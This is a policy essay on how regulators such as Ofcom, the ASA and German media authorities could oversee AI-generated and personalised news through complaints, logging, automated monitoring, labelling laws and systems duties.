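Inception Point AI was the best-known producer of AI podcasts in 2025. Semafor's *AI podcast company releases 3,000 episodes a week* (2025) reported that its episodes cost $1 each and had drawn more than 10 million downloads in two years. Indicator's *This podcast company went all in on AI. It shows* counted 4,749 of its shows on the hosting service Spreaker. Podnews' *Was Inception Point AI just a PR stunt?* (2026) reported that only 300 shows were still active and that the company, now called Liquid Studios, had stopped trying to make money from them. Its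 chief executive, Jeanine Wright, agreed that some of the publicity was meant to get attention but denied that the catalogue was a stunt.

Cheaper producers have appeared since. Podnews' *An AI slopcaster returns* (2026) describes Beatline Sports, a network run by one New York IT engineer. It publishes over 2,000 podcasts a day, or more than 100 hours of audio, apparently for 5 cents. Even if 5 cents covers only one episode, that is a twentieth of what Inception Point paid. Podnews found mispronounced names and factual errors in almost every episode, and no disclosure of AI in any.

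Beatline publishes 2,000 episodes a day, as much audio as four radio stations broadcasting around the clock. It had 158,208 downloads in 30 days, or fewer than three per episode. If one listener in 100,000 complained, there would be one or two complaints a month across the whole network, each about a different episode.

More such shows are likely. Podnews' *More fake shows on the way, as Meta's Muse gets into podcasting* (2026) found over 20 shows on the servers of Muse, a new AI assistant from Meta that can research, voice and host a podcast. The podcast researcher Siobhán McHugh writes that in April 2026, AI-generated podcasts outnumbered human-made ones for the first time in the Podcast Index, a public directory. Some are made with care. *The Thieves Guild*, a fantasy drama with AI voices, has passed a million downloads, and Podnews credits human oversight for its quality.

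The most effective pressure on Beatline so far has been commercial. After Podnews reported in April that its owner was cloning popular podcasts, he could not find a hosting company that would sell advertising for him. He now hosts the shows himself and asks for donations. Losing advertising has limited his income, but he has kept publishing as much as before.

### How often AI news summaries are wrong

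The largest measurement is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), from the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters. Journalists at 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put news questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages, then assessed over 3,000 answers for accuracy, sourcing, context, editorialising and the separation of fact from opinion.

The EBU-BBC study found at least one significant issue in 45% of the AI assistants' answers. According to the German broadcaster DW, which took part, 31% had serious sourcing problems and 20% had major factual errors. The trade site Journalism.co.uk reports in *Nearly half of AI-generated answers contain an error, finds EBU-BBC report* that the assistants differed widely, with significant issues in 76% of Gemini's answers.

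These figures are over a year old and probably too high for current models. The EBU had already seen improvement since a smaller BBC study earlier in 2025. It planned to look for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis, but Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) was still citing the October 2025 results in July 2026. By then, 10% of people in the Reuters Institute's annual survey were using chatbots for news.

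Later, narrower tests are more encouraging about plain falsehoods. The American broadcaster NPR and the ratings company NewsGuard tested chatbots and search engines with false stories that China, Iran and Russia had spread. Huo (2026) reports in *AI chatbots may be better than search engines* that the chatbots mostly debunked them, while the AI summaries above search results did worse. Jordaan (2026) reports in *Three separate audits, three research teams, one common failure* that chatbots could state the facts correctly and still fail on context and judgement, in ways that made conspiracy theories seem more legitimate. A listener would find that hard to put in a complaint, because there may be no false sentence to quote.

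None of these percentages is an error rate for personalised bulletins. The Post's software should make fewer mistakes than an assistant answering an open question, because it works from the paper's own articles and doesn't have to find sources. But the Post's test results suggest that supplying good articles is not enough to prevent mistakes.

### A million listeners and a third of a complaint

Suppose a million people hear the same faulty bulletin and one listener in 100,000 complains. The regulator can expect ten complaints, all about one item. Now suppose each person receives a separate version and 3% of the versions are faulty. At the same complaint rate, the regulator can expect 0.3 complaints about 30,000 faulty versions. These figures are invented, but 3% is well below the EBU's figure of 20% for major factual errors.

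| | One shared bulletin | A separate version for each person |
|---|---|---|
| People who hear a bulletin | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| People who hear a fault | 1,000,000 | 30,000 |
| Expected complaints | 10 | 0.3 |
| Chance of no complaints | 0.005% | 74% |
| Hearings of the fault covered by one upheld complaint | 1,000,000 | 1 |

Complaints drop from ten to 0.3 because fewer people heard a fault. The rate per person affected is the same in both columns, so the drop is not in itself a failure of the system. If the service produced faults at this rate every day, it would mislead a million listeners in 33 days, and the regulator could expect ten complaints by then.

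Those ten complaints would be much less useful than ten about a shared bulletin. Each would concern a different version, possibly with a different fault, so Ofcom could not group them by programme as it does now. An upheld complaint would show only that one person had received a faulty bulletin, which the provider could reasonably call an isolated mistake. To show that 3% of versions were faulty, Ofcom would have to examine versions nobody had complained about.

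Personalisation also makes the people best placed to recognise an error less likely to hear it. If a radio station broadcasts an invented quotation from a politician, the politician's office will probably find out within the hour, because staff or supporters are listening. If the quotation instead appears in 3% of personalised bulletins, an office that generates one bulletin has a 3% chance of hearing it. Only the politician or someone acting for them could bring a fairness complaint to Ofcom, and they may never hear of the quotation.

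Complaints would uncover more faults if many of those faults shared a cause. One mistaken article could produce all 30,000 faulty versions, and a single complaint would then be enough to find the article and every bulletin that used it. If the model made 30,000 unrelated mistakes, the same complaint would lead to only one of them. The regulator would need the provider's records to tell which had happened.

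### Recordings and missing bulletins

British broadcasters must keep recordings for 42 to 90 days, depending on the service. In Australia, Schedule 2 of the Broadcasting Services Act 1992 requires licensees to record news, commentary and discussion about politics or current affairs. They must keep the recording for six weeks, or for 60 days from the broadcast if someone complains. ACMA can order a longer period in special circumstances.

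Australia's periods for keeping recordings are tight even for ordinary radio. If a listener complains a week after the broadcast and gets no reply, the station's 60-day duty under the Act to keep the recording ends a week before the listener can go to ACMA. By then the station could lawfully have deleted the recording, unless ACMA had told the station to keep it longer.

These duties cover only what a licensee broadcasts, so they do not apply to a bulletin that exists only in an app, whether a newspaper or a radio station runs it. The Communications Act 2003 does require British providers of television-like video on demand to keep a copy of each programme for 42 days after it stops being available. If a provider generated a different news video for every viewer, each version could arguably count as a programme it had to keep, though lawmakers probably did not have this in mind.

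Without a copy, an investigator might think of asking the provider to generate the bulletin again. This will usually fail, for several reasons:

- Language models normally choose each word partly at random, so the same request produces different wording.
- The listener's profile has changed, if only because the app has recorded another day of use.
- Journalists may have updated or corrected the source articles.
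- The provider may have changed the model, its instructions or the voice.

If an investigator regenerated the content and found no mistake, the original could still have contained one. Even with all the original inputs, the investigator could at most estimate how often the system makes a particular mistake. This would be useful evidence about the system, but it would not show what the complainant heard.

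Some services, such as Amazon's Alexa, let people find their finished episodes later in the app. But the Post's podcast changes through the day, so a listener who returns in the evening to check a strange claim from the morning may find a different bulletin.

### What to keep in a log

A log that could replace the broadcast recording would need to hold more than the audio, because an investigator would also want to know where a fault came from and who else received it. For each bulletin, a useful log would include:

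- the exact audio and script, with a version number and the time the listener played it;
- the source articles, as they stood when the software used them;
- the stories the software considered and the reasons it selected or rejected them;
- the model, instructions, voice and settings;
- the results of any automatic checks, and any changes a person made;
- any later correction, and whether the listener received it.

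The cost of storage is a weak reason not to keep a copy of each bulletin. A six-minute bulletin at a modest sound quality of 64 kilobits per second takes up about 2.9 megabytes. A million of them a day, each kept for the 42 days that British radio requires, would fill about 121 terabytes. At an assumed price of 2 US cents per gigabyte a month, storing them would cost roughly $2,400 a month, or about a quarter of a cent per listener. Keeping only the scripts would take a tiny fraction of the space.

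Privacy is a more serious objection. An ordinary broadcast recording contains nothing about the audience, but this log would show what each person listened to and what the software had inferred about them. Bulletins that keep returning to cancer treatment, a religious dispute or a particular party reveal a good deal about a listener's health, religion or political opinions, and British and European data protection law gives extra protection to all three kinds of data. If listeners can question the hosts aloud, as the Post planned to allow, the log might also need to record what they say.

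Providers already keep much of this information to run the personalisation, so some of the risk exists without a log. A log would add to it by keeping the data for longer and giving more people a reason to look at it. A provider could reduce the risk by storing each bulletin under a random number and keeping the list that matches numbers to listeners separately. The app could show listeners the number, and anyone who complained would supply it and agree to let the regulator see that one record. The provider would delete the other records on schedule.

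The provider of a personalised service also holds all the evidence that could be used against it. Tampering with the record of a broadcast is risky because a rival or an annoyed listener may have made their own recording. A personalised service could lodge a digital fingerprint of each bulletin with an independent body as soon as the bulletin was made. The fingerprint is a short code computed from the file. If anyone altered the file later, the code would no longer match, so an investigator could detect the change without the independent body seeing the bulletin's contents.

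### Impartiality across separate feeds

Rule 5.5 of Ofcom's Broadcasting Code requires broadcasters to be duly impartial on matters of political controversy, but they may achieve this "within a programme or over a series of programmes taken as a whole". The programmes in the series must be editorially linked, deal with the same or related issues within an appropriate period, and be aimed at a similar audience. New Zealand's Broadcasting Act similarly allows broadcasters to present significant points of view in other programmes while the issue is still current.

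Both rules depend on roughly the same people being able to watch the whole set of programmes. A broadcast viewer who misses Tuesday's reply to Monday's programme could have watched it, but a personalised service may never offer the reply to someone who watched Monday's programme.

A provider might have ten reports on a disputed tax, five mainly for it and five mainly against, and play two to each listener. If the software picks at random, 44% of listeners will hear only one side. If it picks each report from the listener's preferred side 80% of the time, 68% will. When half the audience favours each side, the two sides still get equal airtime across the service. The provider could truthfully show a regulator that its archive and its total output were balanced, even though most of its listeners had heard only one side.

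A regulator could apply the rule in one of three ways, each with a drawback. It could require balance within every bulletin, which is easy to check from a single copy but hard to achieve in a story lasting under two minutes. It could judge all the bulletins one person received over, say, a month. That comes closest to the purpose of the rule, but someone would have to examine that person's listening history. Or it could judge the service's total output, which protects privacy but would miss the problem in the tax example.

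Requiring balance within each bulletin seems the best of these for the most important disputes. Ofcom's code already requires a wide range of significant views on major matters, either in each programme or in clearly linked and timely ones. A provider could meet a similar requirement by giving everyone the same balanced account of a major story and personalising the rest. This would also address Robertson's point about missing important news.

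Accuracy can depend on the listener too. Gina Chua, Semafor's founding executive editor, has suggested that a future bulletin might omit background that the software has recorded the person reading the day before. The shortened version could be clear to someone who had read the earlier article but mislead someone who had opened it and closed it at once. A regulator listening to the audio alone would not know which of the two had received it.

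Most existing personalised services fall outside the impartiality rules, so this difficulty will arise in practice only when a service covered by the rules starts personalising its news.

### Logging, testing and central correction

Software gives providers controls that a radio station never had. They can log every bulletin, test the system before release, and correct all versions from one place. These measures would help, but only if somebody finds the fault.

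A complete log records what a complainant heard, but it does not prompt anyone to complain, and it will not reveal a fault if nobody reads it. It is most useful after the first complaint, when the provider can, for example, search a million scripts for the same false claim. The search would have to allow for different wordings, which a language model can do reasonably well.

Testing works well against common faults. If 3% of scripts are faulty, reviewers who read 100 at random have a 95% chance of finding at least one. Rare faults are much harder to find. If one script in 10,000 contains a dangerous error, a service that sends a million listeners a script each day will send out about 100 dangerous ones daily, but a test of 100 scripts has only a 1% chance of including one. Reviewers would need to read about 30,000 scripts for a 95% chance. A test also covers only the stories available that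 day, and the news changes daily.

The Post's experience shows a more basic limit, which is that testing protects listeners only if a bad result stops the launch. Staff found the faults before the public did, but the company released the podcast anyway. Ofcom's approach to AI would leave a British broadcaster free to make a similar decision, because Ofcom (2026) says the sectors it regulates can deploy AI without its approval if they are confident they can do so responsibly. This limit is an argument for independent audits or a duty on the service as a whole.

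A provider can also have software check every script before anyone hears it. The Post built a system that scored scripts on criteria including factual accuracy and attribution. Suppose a checker catches 90% of the 30,000 faulty scripts in the earlier example and wrongly rejects 5% of the sound ones. The service would have to rewrite about 75,000 scripts, at little expense, and roughly 3,000 faulty ones would still go out. That is a large improvement, but it would be lost if the checker were so similar to the model that wrote the scripts that it missed the same errors. Expected complaints would also fall to about 0.03 a day, or one a month, so a regulator would learn less from complaints as the provider's own checks improved.

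The providers' strongest argument is that they can correct errors centrally. When a radio station corrects a false report, the correction reaches whoever is listening at the time, many of whom never heard the mistake. A personalised service could put the correction at the start of the next bulletin for exactly the 30,000 people who need it. To do so, it must record which version each listener received, and this record is the most sensitive part of the log. It should also keep the faulty originals, because replacing them would destroy the evidence of how many people they misled.

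A regulator's usual remedies would need to change. Ordering a broadcaster to air a correction makes sense when the people who see the correction are largely those who saw the mistake. With a personalised service, the regulator would instead order the provider to trace every version with the same fault, tell the people who received one, and report the number. One complaint would then be enough to correct all 30,000 versions, if the fault had a common cause and the provider still had its records.

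## Monitoring, labels and duties on whole services

Complaints work badly when the audience cannot tell that something is wrong. Three other methods depend less on the audience noticing. A regulator can use software to search for breaches, a law can require labels on AI-generated material, and a systems duty can require a company to assess and reduce risk across its whole service. Regulators already use all three, though mostly outside broadcasting.

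### Ofcom's planned pilot

In 2026/27 Ofcom plans to test whether large language models can help it "analyse content at scale". According to Ofcom's AI strategy, one part of the pilot covers news and the other covers online content for Ofcom's work on prominence, the rules that keep public service channels easy to find on a television set. RadioToday's *Ofcom to test AI on broadcast news* suggests that the software might review news scripts, transcripts and online articles. The strategy doesn't link the pilot to any rule in the Broadcasting Code.

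Ofcom already has much of the equipment it would need for monitoring. It has described using an AI translator with its broadcast recording service to handle complaints (Ofcom, 2025). It could also run the recordings through a language model to check programmes that nobody had complained about, such as nine of the 15 GB News programmes that *The New World* reviewed.

Even a small regulator can find breaches through proactive monitoring without AI. Albania's Audiovisual Media Authority carried out 329 reviews of broadcast content in 2025 and found breaches in 106, according to its *Content monitoring during 2025*. It issued 94 warnings and 12 fines. Ofcom, which regulates a far larger industry, found 14 breaches in the year to March 2026. Albania has different rules, and some of its reviews covered chosen themes, so its 32% breach rate is weak evidence about broadcasting in general.

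### The ASA's monitoring of online advertisements

The Advertising Standards Authority (ASA), the industry-funded body that regulates British advertising, has gone much further. The ASA's *Active Ad Monitoring system* describes software that collects paid ads from social media, search engines and websites, along with influencers' posts. AI models pick out the ads on a chosen topic and flag any that may break a rule. Experts then review the flagged ads and decide whether to act.

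The 2024 figures come from Marketing Beat's *How the ASA used AI to monitor 28 million online ads*, and the 2025 figures come from the ASA's *2025 objectives and KPIs*. The last 2024 figure is calculated from the 84% fall that the ASA reported.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Advertisements scanned | 28 million | 59.6 million |
| Advertisements amended or withdrawn | 33,903 | 22,383 |
| – of these, not for prescription-only medicines | about 2,500 | 399 |

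The ASA scanned twice as many advertisements in 2025 but had a third fewer amended or withdrawn, so the number scanned is a poor measure of what monitoring achieves. Over 98% of the advertisements amended or withdrawn were for prescription-only medicines, which companies may not advertise to the public. Results depend mostly on whether the regulator has a clear rule that many advertisers are breaking in the same way.

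The ASA's AI monitoring system prompts most of the changes and withdrawals of advertisements but a minority of formal rulings. It identified 94% of the advertisements amended or withdrawn in 2024, Marketing Beat reported. In 2025 it led to 68 formal rulings, or 23% of those the ASA published, according to The Media Leader's *ASA's AI monitoring system processed twice as many ads last year*. Most of the other rulings presumably began with complaints. The ASA resolved more than 40,000 complaints that year, concerning 25,397 advertisements.

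In 2012 the ASA spent 5% of its regulatory resources on proactive work and 67% on complaints. By the end of 2025 it spent 45% on proactive work and 38% on complaints, according to the *ASA & CAP Annual Report 2025*. (CAP, the Committees of Advertising Practice, writes the advertising codes.) The ASA's chief executive, Guy Parker, saw room to shift further towards proactive work but called complaints work "vital" and warned against cutting it too far or too fast.

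### KIVI in Germany

Germany's 14 regional media authorities license private broadcasters and enforce some rules online. *How We Use Artificial Intelligence to Combat Hate Speech*, from the Media Authority of North Rhine-Westphalia, describes KIVI, a tool the authorities share. KIVI scans more than 10,000 public profiles and websites a day for hate speech, violence, pornography and other content that may break the law or harm minors. It searches by keyword and analyses pictures and video. When it finds a suspicious page, it follows the links on that page, according to a paper before Schleswig-Holstein's state parliament. Staff review every flag before lawyers see it.

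People still help choose which sites KIVI monitors. Eschricht (2026), a member of the Berlin parliament, asked in *Künstliche Intelligenz in der Telemedienaufsicht* whether outside complaints had put sites on the monitoring list, and the Berlin-Brandenburg media authority said they had. Bavaria's authority, BLM, also uses KIVI to log removal requests from the federal police. It received 1,132 of these requests in 2025.

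Nobody outside the authorities can judge how accurate KIVI is. The tool has found about 130,840 potential violations, but the Berlin-Brandenburg authority told Eschricht that it kept no breakdown of how many its staff had confirmed. The authority put the software's running costs at only roughly €900 a month. Reviewing the flags may be expensive, but the authority did not record how much time staff spent on them.

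### False alarms among a million items

Suppose software checks a million news items, of which 0.1%, or 1,000, break a rule. It catches 95% of the breaches and wrongly flags 1% of everything else. Staff receive 950 correct flags and 9,990 wrong ones, so fewer than one flag in eleven is right, and 50 breaches still go unnoticed. Most flags are wrong, even though the software rarely errs, because lawful items outnumber breaches by 999 to one.

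Real breach rates can be even lower. After rulings against airlines, the ASA monitored 140,000 advertisements in April 2024 and found five that broke the rules, according to Gordons LLP's *ASA and CAP have Published their Annual Report* (2025). The last row below applies that rate to the same imaginary software.

| Share of items in breach | Share of lawful items flagged | Correct flags per million | Wrong flags per million | Share of flags that are correct |
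|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 950 | 9,990 | 9% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 950 | 999 | 49% |
| 1% | 1% | 9,500 | 9,900 | 49% |
| 0.0036% (airline advertisements) | 1% | 34 | 10,000 | 0.3% |

If 300 stations each air 24 bulletins a day with six items in each, they broadcast a million items in just over three weeks. At 15 minutes a flag, checking the 10,940 flags in the first row would take 2,735 hours, which is full-time work for about 27 people over that period. The regulator would then have 950 real breaches to handle every three weeks. Ofcom completed 25 investigations in all of 2025/26, so it would have to sort monitoring results much as it now sorts complaints.

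A second check would make the flags much more reliable. If another model with the same accuracy reviewed every flag and made its mistakes independently, about 900 correct flags and 100 wrong ones would remain. But two language models often misread the same sentence in the same way, so the real gain would be smaller.

A regulator can also use monitoring to measure how common a problem is instead of pursuing each case. For its *Alcohol Pulse Report*, the ASA had language models compare nearly 6,000 alcohol advertisements with all the alcohol rules, and experts checked the advertisements that the models flagged. About 96% appeared to comply, and between 1% and 3% probably did not. The same method could estimate how often a personalised news service gets facts wrong, but the provider would first have to log its bulletins and share a sample.

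### Advertising claims and impartiality

Software can often identify an unlawful advertisement from its content alone. In July 2025 the ASA banned an advertisement from HealthExpress.co.uk that showed part of an injection pen and mentioned a "once-a-week" treatment. Those details were enough to identify a prescription-only medicine, even though the advertisement didn't name it. When a claim needs proof, British advertisers must hold the evidence, so the regulator can ask them for it.

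Impartiality is harder to check because it often depends on material outside the item. Ofcom has to consider a programme's context, which can include other programmes in a linked series. A model given only Monday's transcript would miss an opposing guest who appears on Tuesday. Checking impartiality also requires judging which views on a subject are significant, and competent people disagree about that. Accuracy falls between the two in difficulty. Software can compare a bulletin with other reports, but it will find no match for either an exclusive story or an invented one.

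An undisclosed synthetic host should be one of the easier breaches to check. Monitoring software would have to recognise the voice as synthetic, and then someone could look for a disclosure notice or ask the station. False alarms would be easy to resolve, because a station can quickly show that its presenter exists.

### The free-expression objection

Stations may avoid lawful subjects if they know a regulator's software is monitoring them. Reporting on extremism shares many words with extremist propaganda, so the software may flag it, and even a flag that staff dismiss within minutes may first lead to an awkward letter to the station. Ofcom warns of a similar risk in online moderation, where AI agents may apply rules too broadly and restrict lawful content.

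The German states wanted a specific law for tools like KIVI because such tools affect fundamental rights, according to the Rundfunkkommission der Länder's *Synopse mit Blick auf mögliche medienrechtliche Anpassungen* (2025). Their draft, the *Ninth State Treaty amending state treaties on media law* (2025), would let media authorities scan text, images, audio and video automatically. The draft covers broadcasting, online media and content behind access restrictions.

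VAUNET, the association of private German broadcasters, objected to the extension in its response to the *Diskussionsentwurf der Rundfunkkommission der Länder zur Anpassung des Medienstaatsvertrags (2025)*. It argued that licensed broadcasters are not a source of the hate and violence that KIVI was built to find. It wanted the law to reserve every judgement about a breach for a human, and to make authorities tell the accused how far software had influenced the case. The request for disclosure is reasonable, even though VAUNET's members would naturally prefer less scrutiny, because a station cannot answer a case properly if it doesn't know what the software flagged or missed. The German authorities also have a fair reason for keeping KIVI's keyword lists secret, since publishers could otherwise adapt their wording to avoid detection.

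Another fear is that the state will use the results for other purposes. *Landesmedienanstalten durchsuchen Internet mit KI-Tool und leiten Ergebnisse an den Verfassungsschutz weiter* (Wagner, 2026) cites reports in the newspaper *Die Welt* that some media authorities exchange information with domestic intelligence services. An unnamed source told the newspaper that this information included KIVI's results. The authorities deny carrying out blanket surveillance. Wagner and Eschricht both belong to the far-right AfD, which those services have monitored, so neither is a neutral critic. But several state governments confirmed some exchange of information. A complaints system gathers much less data that anyone could misuse in this way.

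### Article 50 of the EU AI Act

A label could tell an audience about AI before anyone has to detect it. Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act, most of which has applied since 2 August 2026, contains the broadest set of labelling duties outside Asia. Three of them matter for media:

- Companies that provide AI systems must mark synthetic audio, images, video and text "in a machine-readable format", so that software can detect it.
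- Organisations that use AI to make a deepfake must disclose that the content is artificial.
- Organisations that publish AI-generated text to inform the public "on matters of public interest" must disclose that too.

In May 2026, EU negotiators agreed to give systems already on the market until 2 December 2026 to add the marks required by the first duty. They did not postpone the other two duties. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

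The duty to label text does not apply if the text has undergone human review or editorial control and a person or company holds editorial responsibility for it. *KI im Mediensektor* (2026) names three German broadcast services that rely heavily on machine-generated content, bigGPT, Absolut Radio AI and Studio 47, and reports that almost all German media codes promise to keep a human involved. A newsroom that keeps this promise will usually have no duty to label its text. The Act doesn't specify how thorough the review must be, and audiences cannot tell how carefully a text was checked.

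The deepfake duty has no such exception, but it covers only content that resembles existing people, objects, places, entities or events and falsely appears authentic. Thy's cloned voice easily meets that definition, but a newsreader invented from written prompts may not, because she resembles no particular person. If journalists have checked every word she reads, the station could argue that it owes the audience no notice. An accurate bulletin whose AI voice is hidden from listeners, which breaks Australia's commercial radio code, might therefore be lawful in Europe.

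People must also receive the information by the time they are first exposed to the content. Channel 4's *Dispatches* told viewers only at the end that its presenter was AI-generated, which would be too late if she counted as a deepfake. The channel might then rely on a less strict rule for evidently creative or satirical works, which must still disclose the deepfake but may do so in a way that doesn't spoil the work.

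German officials have also disagreed about who should enforce the rules on media. In a submission from the Staatskanzlei Rheinland-Pfalz, the office of one state's premier, the states told the federal government that the constitution makes them responsible for media regulation. VAUNET agreed that the media authorities should supervise compliance with most of Article 50, partly because they are independent of government.

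### Labelling laws in China, South Korea and India

China's labelling rules took effect on 1 September 2025. AI services must add both a label that people can see or hear and a hidden one in the file's metadata. For audio, the audible label can be a spoken notice or a distinctive sound. Platforms must look for the hidden label and warn users about suspected AI content that lacks one. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the state's internet regulator, announced in February 2026 that it had penalised more than 13,000 accounts over unlabelled AI content.

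South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, requires labels from companies that supply AI products and services. The act generally does not cover customers who use those products to make something else, so a radio station with a synthetic host may have no duty under it. The government promised a grace period of at least a year before imposing fines.

India's rules, in force since 20 February 2026, apply to online platforms and the tools they offer. Synthetic audio must begin with a clear spoken disclosure. Large platforms must ask users whether their uploads are synthetic and must use technical means to check the answers. The rules would apply to a fake newsreader on a video platform but not to one on licensed radio.

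### Missing labels and removable watermarks

People often ignore disclosure rules. For a report published in May 2025, the ASA collected 50,000 pieces of content from 390 British influencers on Instagram and TikTok and checked a sample of the advertisements its system had flagged. About 57% followed the rule on labelling advertisements, 9% used unclear wording and 34% had no label at all. Compliance had risen from 35% in 2021. Compliance with a new rule on AI voices could easily be lower, because the advertising rule was well established and a suitable label can be as short as "Ad".

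Machine-readable marks do not depend on the publisher's memory or honesty. Provenance data are stored with a file and record how it was made or edited. A watermark is a faint pattern in the sound or picture itself that software can detect. An FM radio receives only the sound, so provenance data do not reach the listener, but a watermark is more likely to survive the broadcast.

A watermark may not survive deliberate removal. For its paper *The Attribution Toolkit*, Ofcom ran its own experiment on common watermarking schemes and found that people could remove the marks from images. It recommended making watermarks more resistant to tampering. The experiment used images, so it doesn't establish how well an audio watermark would survive a station's sound processing or a deliberate attack.

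Watermarks are still useful because finding an AI company's watermark in a daily radio programme would give a regulator strong evidence of a synthetic voice, although failing to find one would prove very little. A routine software scan might have identified Thy without a tip, provided that the voice carried a watermark that survived transmission. However, the audience cannot learn from any label whether the news is true.

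### Systems duties in Britain and the European Union

The UK's Online Safety Act 2023 covers services where users share content with one another, search services and services that publish pornography. The first two kinds must assess the risk that people will encounter illegal content, take proportionate steps to reduce that risk, and remove illegal content quickly once they know about it. Those that children are likely to use must also assess and reduce risks to children. Ofcom judges whether each service has taken appropriate steps.

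Some of Ofcom's powers over these companies would be useful against a maker of personalised news. Ofcom can demand documents and data, appoint an outside expert to report on a service, carry out an audit, and require a company to demonstrate how its algorithms work. It can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. It fined one pornography provider £700,000 in September for lacking age checks and another £30,000 for ignoring a request for information (Ofcom, 2026).

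The EU's Digital Services Act places similar but wider duties on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Each must assess its "systemic risks" every year, reduce them, and pay for an independent audit. The European Audiovisual Observatory lists illegal content, electoral manipulation and threats to fundamental rights among these risks. Under the Act, one way to reduce risk is to mark deepfakes prominently. Regulators can demand data, and approved researchers can apply for access.

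Neither law requires news to be accurate. The British Act covers a false story only if it is illegal or falls into a category harmful to children. Few mistaken bulletins would qualify. A quotation invented by an AI system, for example, is probably not illegal. The European Act can cover lawful falsehoods, but only as part of a risk across a very large service. YouTube might have to consider whether large numbers of fake newsreaders endanger an election, but it would not break the law just because one of them was wrong.

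Many makers of AI news are outside both laws. Ofcom (2026) said in February that the Online Safety Act does not cover a chatbot if it interacts only with its own user, doesn't search multiple websites or databases, and cannot generate pornography. An app that turns one newspaper's articles into a private podcast appears to meet all three conditions. An assistant that searches many news sites might count as a search service, but its duties would still concern illegal content and harm to children. Ofcom is preparing for new powers over AI services under recent legislation, and these powers may narrow the gap for illegal content.

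### Ofcom's Grok investigation

The most prominent British test of a systems duty on AI content involves Grok, xAI's chatbot. At the start of 2026, people were using Grok's account on the social network X to make and share sexual images of real people, including children. Ofcom contacted X on 5 January, opened a formal investigation on 12 January and sent legally binding requests for information the following week.

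The law limited the case from the start. Ofcom could examine what X had done about images that users shared on its network, but it could not investigate the creation of illegal images in the separate Grok app, because nobody was sharing them with other users there. The harm to the person pictured might be the same in both cases.

By 3 February, X had said that it had introduced measures to address the problem. Public pressure and the threat of a penalty had apparently produced some change within a month, well before any finding. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) explains that Ofcom narrowed the case in October to X's duties on illegal content. Ofcom made no findings on the duties to protect children. In early December, after almost 11 months, the case was still open and Ofcom had announced no provisional decision.

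Ofcom's investigation found that, under specific conditions, accounts without age verification could still see pornography that X was supposed to restrict. Public reports had not revealed this fault, which was not directly related to the Grok reports that had started the case. X fixed it immediately once Ofcom raised it. An investigator with access to a company's systems can find faults that few users would ever encounter, and overseeing personalised news would require this ability.

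But Ofcom acted on the original problem after "widespread reports" about Grok, so people had to notice the images first. A sexual image of a real person is also far easier to recognise as wrong than an invented quotation in a plausible bulletin.

Duties on whole services also depend on complaints day to day. X now sends Ofcom quarterly reports on how it handles user reports of suspected hate and terror content (Ofcom, 2026). According to Telecompaper's *Ofcom updates on X content monitoring and Grok investigation*, the first report showed that X was reviewing these posts faster, but Ofcom still had concerns about how effectively X removed illegal ones.

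European enforcement has been slow too. The European Commission opened a case against X in December 2023 and, according to a document from the German parliament, the Bundestag, fined it €120 million on 5 December 2025. The fine was for misleading verification badges, an inadequate archive of advertisements and poor access for researchers. The Commission could establish these faults without deciding whether any particular post was true.

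### Comparison with complaints

The table compares the methods as they would apply to AI-generated news and presenters.

| | Complaints | Automated monitoring | Labels | Systems duties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing | Needs someone to hear the item and suspect a fault | Finds faults nobody reported, if the regulator can access the content | Reveals AI if the label survives and people see it; doesn't reveal errors | Can reveal hidden patterns, but cases often begin with public reports |
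| Speed | Months | Flags within hours or days, then human review | Immediate | Risk assessment comes first; enforcement can take a year or more |
| Cost | Public finds the fault; regulator assesses it | Cheap scanning, expensive review | Mostly paid by publishers and AI companies | Mostly paid by the service, but the regulator needs specialists |
| Contestability | Both sides argue about one recording and one rule | Difficult if the search criteria are secret | Easy to check a missing notice, harder to prove that AI was used | Company can reply before a decision; a user normally has no say in it |
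| Independence from government | Anyone can start a case, including against a station the government likes | Regulator chooses what to search for | Depends on the enforcer, which in China is a state body | Depends on the enforcer, which for the largest EU platforms is the Commission |

Monitoring has its clearest advantage over complaints in detecting problems, because software can check a whole day's radio and compare stations. If a shared AI system repeated an error in bulletins on 20 stations, each listener might hear it only once, but software could find the other instances and match them. To monitor private bulletins, the regulator would need a law giving it access, along with protection for what the bulletins reveal about each listener.

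The approaches differ less in speed than they appear to. Software can flag a false report within minutes, but the regulator must still hear the station's side before penalising it. The regulator saves the most time when it can settle the matter informally. The ASA had 22,383 advertisements amended or withdrawn in 2025 but published only about 300 formal rulings.

A regulator's independence depends partly on money and appointments. The media authority for Hamburg and Schleswig-Holstein (MA HSH) receives 1.89% of the broadcasting fee in its area, according to its *Bericht 2025*, so it doesn't have to ask ministers for a budget. But even an independent regulator's choice of search terms can be political. A regulator that scanned only left-wing or only right-wing stations would find breaches on only one side. Complaints come from people with opposing views, and no single official decides what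 the public may object to, although campaigns can distort the total.

Complaints also give regulators information that software lacks. The fire service worker named in a false report knows she never said the words attributed to her. A voice actor can recognise a clone of his voice, and a staff member may know that nobody reviewed the morning's bulletin. Other complaints help a regulator judge what the generally accepted standards are. People are still willing to report problems even where automated tools are in use. heise online's *Youth Protection 2025* found that one German youth-protection hotline received 28,598 reports in 2025.

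A complainant can also expect an answer about a particular wrong. Ofcom's online safety cases do not provide one, because Ofcom does not decide individual complaints about posts. Monitoring might show that a news service is 99% accurate without helping a person whom the service falsely describes as a criminal. To correct that error, the regulator needs a process that the person harmed can start.
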